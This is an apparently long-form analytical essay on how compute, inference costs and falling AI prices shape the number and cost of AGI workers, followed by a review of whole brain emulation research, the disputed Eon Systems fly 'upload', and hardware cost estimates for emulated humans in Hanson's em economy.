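A developer can make a system more capable by using more computing power to train it or by letting it run longer on each request. The two choices affect the price and number of AI workers differently.

The fleet in the worked example could train the model it runs in about 17 hours, using 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text needs a hundred times as much computing and would take the fleet ten weeks. The fleet could then run only a million copies instead of ten million. The developer can avoid this loss by keeping the model small and training it on a hundred times as much text, but that much good text may not exist, and scaling laws predict a smaller improvement from the same amount of computing.

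A model that can already make good use of extra tokens can think longer without a new training run. But if it thinks ten times as long about each task, it does a tenth as much work on the same chips for as long as it is used. Training that costs $1 billion adds ten cents to the cost of each task when spread over ten billion tasks, while a dollar's worth of thinking per task adds a dollar to each, no matter how many tasks there are.

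The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress imposes a lasting cost of this kind. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument, training by reward helps mostly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so customers have to pay for them to get the benefit. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that the estimate rests on thin data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

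The reply is right about abilities that AI systems have had for a while, but the first AGI will by definition be at the frontier. If developers achieve it mainly through longer thinking, it will start near the bottom of the table, with perhaps ten thousand workers at over $100 an hour. Its owner would probably use them for research or high-value engineering and leave routine work such as invoicing to people. If the ability comes mainly from training and the model stays small, the same chips could run millions of cheap workers within days of the end of the training run.

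### How fast prices fall

The first AGI's price may therefore matter less than how quickly it falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, so the cost includes the long hidden reasoning of recent models. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on difficult science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for fixing real software was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, and the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

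Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can occur together. If computing a given answer becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small improvement takes a hundred times more computing, the best answer becomes ten times more expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a high-effort version of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. The evidence for the upward trend is limited, however, because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark.

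Some of the progress at the frontier came from this extra spending, but how much depends on the kind of work. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast when they held cost constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how long a task models could complete when their cost was capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of a person's. Task length kept growing under these caps, so programming by AI, at least, has not improved merely because customers pay more for it.

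*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Its main index fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which is less than twofold a year. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and rated each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks. He then used a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a given quality changes as new products replace old ones. Statisticians use the same method for computers and other fast-improving goods. An index that follows each model's own price, as many official statistics would, fell only about 7% a year, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model.

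Zhu found a slower rate partly because his index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the models that gave the best value. Zhu also measured the price per token. He could not establish any decline in the price of completed tasks, but most of his token counts were measured in the summer of 2026 and applied to earlier months. The most recent estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI, is that the price of completing a task has fallen thirteenfold every year since 2023. Zhu could not test this estimate because his data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

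How long an AGI would remain a luxury depends greatly on which rate of price decline is used. Suppose it costs $1,000 an hour at first and must cost $100 an hour to compete with a software engineer. The price would take 11 months to fall that far at Emberson and Roodman's rate, 17 months at a fivefold fall each year, which is near the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and four and a half years at Zhu's rate.

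The faster rates are the better guide for an employer, who will look for the cheapest system that can do the job. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of the highest scores fell fastest, by about 31-fold a year on the science questions, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest scores. But all these estimates rely on public benchmarks, and models may have seen the questions during training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut his estimate of the price decline by more than half under two of his three statistical treatments. A cheap new model that has memorised the answers will do better on the test than at work, so the price of useful work is probably falling more slowly than the thirteenfold estimate.

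A shortage of chips could also keep prices up. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while demand for tokens appears to grow about tenfold. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which is consistent with a shortage, though his margin of error also allows a modest decline. An AGI would greatly increase demand, since every employer could use one. Until chips became plentiful, its owner could charge close to a human wage for work that cost a few cents to produce.

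### Who has an AGI first, and who has one a year later

Running an AGI requires both its trained parameters and chips. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could run 15 million copies of the first model in the table or 15,000 workers of the last kind. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so the companies with the most chips when AGI arrives will be those that started building well before anyone knew when it would arrive.

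The companies that train the best models do not control most of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, Epoch AI reports, and Google controls more of it than anyone else. A developer that doesn't own enough chips has to rent them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The owners of the data centres could therefore take a large share of an AGI's earnings and might be able to decide who uses it.

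The parameters spread much more easily, because some developers publish them and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) includes a May 2026 estimate by Emberson and Jack Edwards that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Smaller open models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that those able to run on a consumer graphics card reached frontier performance within a year.

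A four-month lag in test scores does not guarantee that an open AGI will follow the first closed one in four months. Developers of open models might keep an AGI to themselves, or their governments might forbid publication. If the first AGI depends on very long thinking, a home computer might run the same program but take weeks over a task that a data centre finishes in an hour.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities (2023)* explains why the first owner may stay ahead even if publication continues. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more people build systems of a given ability, but they also let the largest investors build more capable ones while others catch up with their earlier systems.

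If these patterns continue, one or a few companies with access to enormous fleets of chips will have AGI first. A year later, many companies, universities and governments could have an equally good system, but they could run far fewer copies of it. An organisation with 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $500 million at New Carlisle's prices, could run 100,000 copies of the first model in the table but only 100 workers of the last kind. Large countries face the same constraint. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, by Epoch AI's estimate, so with identical software it could run about one AI worker for every fourteen at Colossus 2.

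## What it takes to emulate a human brain

The stock of chips limits how many AI workers an owner can run, but the owner first needs a program for the chips to run. Brain emulation would provide that program by copying a human brain. When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, this was almost entirely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the seventeen years of work since then. It describes large advances in every part of the job, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

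The report takes its distinction between simulation and emulation from the roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

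Either program could write routine letters in the diarist's style, but predicting what the diarist would do in an emergency would require the emulation.

Nobody knows what level of detail is enough to emulate a brain. Experts disagree about whether a copy must include individual molecules, the cells that support neurons, or the rest of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues require a model to have at least a complete and verified connectome, many types of cell, several interacting systems of chemical signals, and connections that grow and disappear. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. No existing model scores highly on every one of these conditions, and a model that met them all could still be inaccurate.

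### Recording a living brain

Emulating a brain involves recording its activity, mapping its structure and then running a model built from both. Researchers record which neurons are active, and when, as a living animal senses and moves. Modellers use part of this recording to set the adjustable numbers in their equations and keep the rest to test whether the finished model behaves like the brain.

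Electrodes pick up electrical signals with millisecond precision, but they record from at most a few thousand neurons and damage tissue when inserted. Calcium imaging covers many more. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. They have captured about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain this way, and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. But the camera typically takes 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike (the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal). Sessions last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place.

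Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. The record for the worm *C. elegans* is about half. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. He is answering critics, who often ask why emulation has failed even for the worm. His reply is fair, because a small nervous system can be harder to record than a large one, but the simplest test of brain emulation is still incomplete.

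The shortfall is far greater for mammals. Schons assumes that a full recording would sample every neuron 200 times a second. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so recording them all would take 14 billion measurements a second. The best imaging so far makes about 20 million (a million neurons, 20 times a second). Researchers would need to increase this 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human.

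*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the full report, puts growth in recording capacity at about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The full report gives a hundredfold gain since 2008, or about fifteenfold per decade. At these rates, whole-brain recording would reach the mouse in another 24 to 40 years and humans in 50 to 85. These estimates may be optimistic, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make whole-brain recording extremely hard in any mammal. Emulating a human brain this century will therefore probably require inferring what most of its neurons do from their structure.

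### Mapping the wiring

The second stage starts with a dead brain and produces a connectome. In the standard method, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. It sometimes joins two neurons by mistake or loses a branch, so people check and correct the result. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), this proofreading took 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, a map of an adult fruit fly's brain.

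The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. The team's computer had too little memory for the job (64 kilobytes), so they traced neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The summary projects $1 per neuron by 2030. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1.

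The cost of tracing a fish neuron is a poor guide to the cost for a mammal. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and 10,000 times the volume, so there is about twenty times as much tissue to photograph and trace per neuron.

Expansion microscopy might lower the cost. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twenty times, so they can trace connections with a light microscope. The method also preserves labels that show which proteins are present, most of which electron microscopy misses. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has added protein "barcodes" that give each neuron a distinct colour, which software can use to match fragments of the same cell. For images from electron microscopes, Google's AI tool PATHFINDER now does much of the proofreading. Schons puts its speed at 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain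 is about 500 cubic millimetres, so finishing one in five years would take about 170 streams of work at that speed, running day and night.

Storing images of a mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would also take about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and a human brain would take at least two thousand times as much. New compression methods can shrink such files up to 128-fold. Mapping is therefore a problem of money, machines and labour, and researchers can take as long as they like because preserved tissue stays still.

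Progress since the report has been quick. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole central nervous system, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the equivalent for a male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted this map from its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), which gives 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the map the largest brain map to date. Making it still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

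Both maps include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which FlyWire lacked. Modellers can now trace the path of a command from the brain towards the legs without guessing at the connections below the neck.

### Running the model, and what the map leaves out

In the third stage, modellers combine the map with whatever recordings exist and produce a program that behaves like the brain, ideally one that controls a virtual or robotic body. The best-known example is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They represented each of about 140,000 neurons as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Incoming signals raise or lower the unit's voltage, which drifts back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the unit fires and sends a signal to the neurons it connects to. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

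*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *c* × *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain. Mineault explains that the team found *c* by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing.

This crude model worked surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced a grooming circuit. Wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information about what a fly's brain does. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and they tested only a few simple reactions.

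Counting synapses doesn't reveal how much current each one passes, how long it delays a signal or how readily the receiving neuron fires. These properties depend on molecules that electron microscopy mostly doesn't show. Researchers can try to infer the properties from recordings, but many combinations of values may fit the same recording equally well. To tell these combinations apart, researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and see what changes.

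Randi and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, used light to activate individual neurons in the worm and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, many of which are neuromodulators, substances that change how other neurons respond. Neuromodulators help explain why a hungry animal and a full one react differently to the same smell. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of these chemicals, and most models leave them out.

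The most serious omission from a connectome, for an emulated worker, is how the brain learns. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience, but a connectome records only their state at death, not the rules by which they change. To find those rules, researchers would have to watch synapses in living animals as they learn, but the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. Shiu's model, like most others, therefore keeps every connection at a fixed strength and cannot learn. A human emulation built the same way might remember its childhood but form no new lasting memories. Its owner could not train it for a job, the first step in Hanson's plan for mass copying.

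Zanichelli and colleagues propose to solve this with small animals. Researchers would record, stimulate and map the same individual worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. They would then apply these findings to mammals, whose neurons they can map but not fully record. The plan is reasonable, but it makes emulation less of an alternative to scientific insight than the 2008 roadmap suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach needs the local rules by which a brain's state changes, most of which researchers still have to discover.

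Flies may also be unusually easy to emulate. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does and varies little from one fly to another, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. A method that works on flies could miss most of what distinguishes one person from another.

### From worm to human

The table gives the best results for the five organisms that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, updated with the 2026 fly maps.

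| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawls in a realistic zigzag and responds to basic sensory signals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, map unfinished | About 80% of the brain, too slowly for single spikes | Predicts activity in an eye-movement circuit; a virtual body follows moving patterns |
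| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,691 with the nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predicts activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | 50,000 neurons from one column of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny regions, in hospital patients | All 86 billion neurons, with mostly guessed wiring |

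Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years but are still far from emulating it faithfully. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, modelled the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team used measurements from other species for the rest. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, signals pass in both directions, and the model produced the zigzag in the table.

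Simeon and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted roughly the next 20 seconds of neural activity without using the worms' wiring, which makes this simulation by the roadmap's definition.

The zebrafish may be the next animal to have a complete map. Researchers were still building it in September 2026, according to the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, and they are combining it with recordings of activity and the molecular types of neurons. The small-animal plan requires this combination, so the fish could be more informative than another fly map.

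The human entry is the least like an emulation, although it sounds the most impressive. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons says the scan was a million times too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses. The experiment showed that a computer can run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but the model could not have reproduced anyone's mind because the scan did not record individual connections.

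Together, these results support the summary's conclusion that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data. If hardware were the obstacle, researchers would have emulated the worm long ago, since Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself and eating a piece of banana. Michael Andregg, its chief executive, announced on X that "we've uploaded a fruit fly" and called it a real uploaded animal. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining how Eon had measured it.

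Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed within days, describes a fly assembled from existing parts. The brain is Shiu's model (Shiu now works at Eon). A second model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, represents part of the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. It already had controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk.

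Eon connected these parts in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads.
3. Eon's software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left".
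4. The body's controllers carry out the instruction, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore chooses between actions but doesn't work out how to perform them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into the movement of six legs. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom if dusty, eat if it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The simulated fly followed invisible taste cues, though viewers may have assumed it was looking for the banana. Eon describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected the fly's behaviour.

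Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues illustrated the objection in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. It succeeded, even though worms have no legs, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to the body in this way might do as well.

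The sphinx may not match Eon's method exactly. Brunton's team used deep reinforcement learning to connect the worm's neurons to the legs. The Transmitter reports that Eon did too, but Eon's own account describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, a fly that walks convincingly is not evidence that its brain model is right. Shiu's original comparison with real flies is better evidence, and the video added little to it.

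Some of the strongest criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence and that it had ignored him. Hanson, also an adviser, reposted the comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Sandberg, a third adviser, was more welcoming and looked forward to seeing what worked and what didn't. To neuroscientists, "upload" implies that a particular animal, with its memories and habits, continues in the computer. Eon's fly combined data from several animals and could not learn. It also could not fly, the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates told The Verge in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

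Eon is much more modest in its written account than in its announcement. There it calls the fly a work in progress, lists hunger, hormones and learning among the things largely missing, and warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough. Shiu told The Transmitter that he would rather call it a "digital twin" or an embodied model. When The Verge put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by "uploaded" but argued that uploading comes in degrees. Accuracy does come in degrees, but if any model that uses real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024.

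Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a better test, which is to examine the model's neural activity. A faithful model should reproduce the patterns and rhythms of a living fly's neurons, even while the fly is idle. These include the neurons of its internal compass, a ring of cells that tracks which way the fly is facing.

The new maps that include a nerve cord could remove the need for Eon's biggest shortcut, but hobbyists have so far used them mostly for stunts. After the September release, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing the games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault traced the code where he could and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

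### Cost and time estimates for mouse and human

Most published estimates for the mouse cover only the wiring map. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at $7–21 billion, and estimated up to 17 years of work. It assumed twenty electron microscopes running continuously for five years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough, if expansion microscopy, barcodes and automatic tracing all work at the scale of a whole brain. Proofreading made up about 97% of Wellcome's total, so even if imaging were free, proofreading costs would have to fall at least seventyfold to fit his budget. Nobody has yet shown this on more than a small piece of a mouse brain. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites a more cautious estimate from researchers of another 10 to 15 years.

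Emulation costs more than mapping alone because it also needs recordings, experiments on living animals and tested models. The 2025 summary estimates that emulating an animal with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade. It estimates that a mouse project would cost $1 billion or more and gives no completion date. Eon said in March 2026 that it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Unless mapping becomes far faster than even Schons expects, the company would have to begin without a complete mouse connectome.

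For a human brain, the summary suggests a coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of the Human Genome Project, costing $10 billion or more, "in about a decade or more". That seems to be when the effort might become feasible, which would be before it finished. The cost could also be well above $10 billion. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so scaling up Schons' $100 million figure for a mouse gives $120 billion for the map alone, close to the summary's $100 billion budget for a human connectome. Schons expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades". His forecast is based on trends in mapping and recording, and depends on someone paying to turn neuroscience into an industrial operation. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulation.

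Since current forecasts for AGI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, an emulation would have to arrive at the early end of Schons' range to be the first AGI. Advances in AI could bring emulation forward, as they already have by reducing the labour of tracing neurons. They would speed up the study of learning less, because an experiment that follows a mouse's synapses for a month takes a month however good the software is. If an AI system could do most of the remaining neuroscience by itself, AGI would probably have arrived before the first human emulation.

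## What an emulated person would cost and be like

The owner of a brain emulation could copy it like any other file. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) explores the consequences. He calls these emulations ems and imagines them doing nearly all the world's work. He assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard economics, physics and psychology. A recent estimate suggests that an em would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run on today's chips, so it matters which of his conclusions depend on ems being cheap.

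### Hanson's economy of copies

In Hanson's economy, an employer trains one em for a job and makes as many copies as the work requires. Each copy starts with the same memories and habits, then diverges. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it finishes. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever each one learned is lost. This all requires emulations accurate enough to preserve a trained skill, and ems who don't mind ending after a day's work.

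His typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. He expects running costs to rise in proportion to speed, up to at least a million times human speed, so an hour of thought, as the em experiences it, costs about the same at any speed in that range. This assumes that engineers can divide a brain's work among parallel hardware as finely as they like.

In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. If ems earned much more than that, people would make more copies until there was no profit left in doing so. Hanson thinks that 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, plus 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to push wages this low. He also assumes competitive markets and little regulation. The economist Bryan Caplan, otherwise a critic of the book, accepts the wage argument on the website Econlib. He considers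 Malthus's theory of subsistence wages a failure for biological humans but thinks it would apply to minds that anyone can copy. Because factories could produce workers as fast as machines, the economy would double every few weeks. Ordinary humans would earn nothing from work and live on what they owned.

In Hanson's book, ems keep human motives because brains are too complicated to redesign. Their makers can adjust these brains, perhaps weakening an interest in art or sex, but cannot usefully rearrange them. A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor raises the possibility that adjusting the intelligence of an emulated bonobo might produce something superhuman. Minds would then be much easier to alter than Hanson assumes.

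Hanson's weakest assumption now is that ems would arrive when other AI research was less than halfway to human ability, giving ems a long period without competition. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, quotes Schons's estimate that the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, with a possible delay of another 20 to 50 years. Ems would probably enter a labour market that already included AGI.

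### How many chips one person needs

The memo also contains the most detailed recent estimate of what an emulated person would cost. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices containing the calculation, so its steps need checking.

They start from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as moderately complex. It divides each neuron into five connected compartments and calculates the flow of ions through the membrane of each. Its synapses weaken with heavy use and then recover. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, at a cost of about 8 FLOP per synapse and 345 per neuron for each update:

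- 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 8 FLOP × 10,000 per second = 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s
- 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons × 345 FLOP × 10,000 per second = 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

An H100 can do only 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s of this work at standard precision. Its much higher nominal rate comes from circuits that multiply large, regular tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are too irregular to be simulated that way. One em therefore needs about 209,000 chips for the arithmetic alone.

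Nearly all of that arithmetic is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires about once a second and most updates to a synapse happen when no signal is reaching it. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives needs about 100 FLOP per signal, or 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. In theory this cuts the total about 44-fold. The memo's range for the saving in practice is 10-fold to 50-fold.

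Zanichelli and colleagues expect the same change to save "several orders of magnitude", even if the computer still updates the neurons at every step. That is hard to reconcile with the figures above, because updating the neurons alone takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which limits the saving to less than 50-fold. The neuron figure looks sound, at 690 FLOP per compartment per millisecond. This is within the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for neuron models of this type, so the smaller saving is safer to use.

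After this saving, the number of chips depends on memory, because the computer has to store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues left out long-term learning, and adding it roughly doubles the total to 5.4 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces that to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and rents for about $2 an hour.

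| Synapses kept | Memory | H100s, by division | H100s, as the memo rounds them | Cost per hour, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses. The memo's main text says it might reduce the cost further, but the appendix shows that the central estimate of 20,000 chips already includes it. Nobody has tested pruning on a realistic brain simulation. It is also hard to reconcile with learning, since a synapse that is weak today may be strong next year. Without pruning, the better estimate is 40,000 chips or slightly more.

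A bigger uncertainty is whether the model has enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware needs "radically uncertain" and note that the 2008 roadmap's estimates ran from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of the roadmap's levels: 10<sup>18</sup> for a network of spiking neurons, 10<sup>22</sup> for detailed electrical behaviour and 10<sup>25</sup> if the chemistry of each cell matters. At 10<sup>22</sup>, one em updated at every step would need about 150 million H100s, several times the world's supply. The estimate of 20,000 chips therefore applies only if a fairly simple model turns out to be faithful.

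### Speed, price and the million-chip fleet

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating those neurons once takes about 11 microseconds at the chip's top speed for low-precision arithmetic. An em running at human speed has 100 microseconds for each update. At five times human speed it has 20, which leaves a little time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed it has only 10, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

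That limit is optimistic, because real programs rarely reach a chip's top rate. At 30% of that rate, the arithmetic would take 38 microseconds and the em could run at most 2.6 times as fast as a person. The Fudan University simulation used simpler neurons than these and ran far slower than a real brain.

Spreading the same brain over more chips could make it run faster, but communication between the chips soon limits the speed. At a thousand times human speed, an update must finish in a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 metres. A warehouse full of chips is too large to synchronise that often, but it may not need to. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, and a well-arranged program could use that delay. Hanson's thousandfold speed might therefore be possible on compact machines built for the purpose. A millionfold is much less plausible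 with this kind of model, because each update would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, and a chip that performs a billion steps a second takes a whole nanosecond for one step.

Running the em costs $40,000 an hour. Because it runs at one to five times human speed, an hour of its own working time costs $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the memo's figure of $200 for a senior professional. A million H100s could run 50 ems at 20,000 chips each, or 25 without pruning. The same chips could run 10,000 copies of an AI model that reasons at length, or ten million copies of a small one that answers immediately.

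Hardware will improve before anyone has a human brain emulation to run on it. The price has to fall 200-fold for an em at human speed to match the professional. If the performance a dollar buys keeps growing 49% a year, as Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, that will take 13 years. Memory has improved more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues compare NEC's Earth Simulator of 2004, which had 10 terabytes, with today's El Capitan supercomputer, which has 5.4 petabytes, a 540-fold increase in about twenty years. At that rate, assuming the two machines had similar budgets, the price would reach $200 in about 17 years. On either trend, ems could cost no more than people by the late 2040s, when Schons thinks the first might exist. The 40-fold to 200-fold penalty applies to today's chips. But AI programs would run on the same improved hardware, so ems would still cost far more than AI programs.

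### What would make an em cheaper

Simpler neurons would help with speed more than with price. The simplest spiking model needs only 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-compartment neuron, so the arithmetic would no longer limit the em to five times human speed. But the synapses would still fill the memory. At the memo's estimate of about 100 bits to specify each synapse, the wiring alone occupies 2.1 petabytes, or 27,000 chips. Michael Andregg of Eon Systems is more hopeful. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023), he suggested that the job may be easier than people assume if simulating the brain's circuits is enough, though he too called connectivity a significant challenge. For now, detailed models need very large machines even for small brains. Researchers who simulated a mouse cortex used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with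 158,976 nodes, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*.

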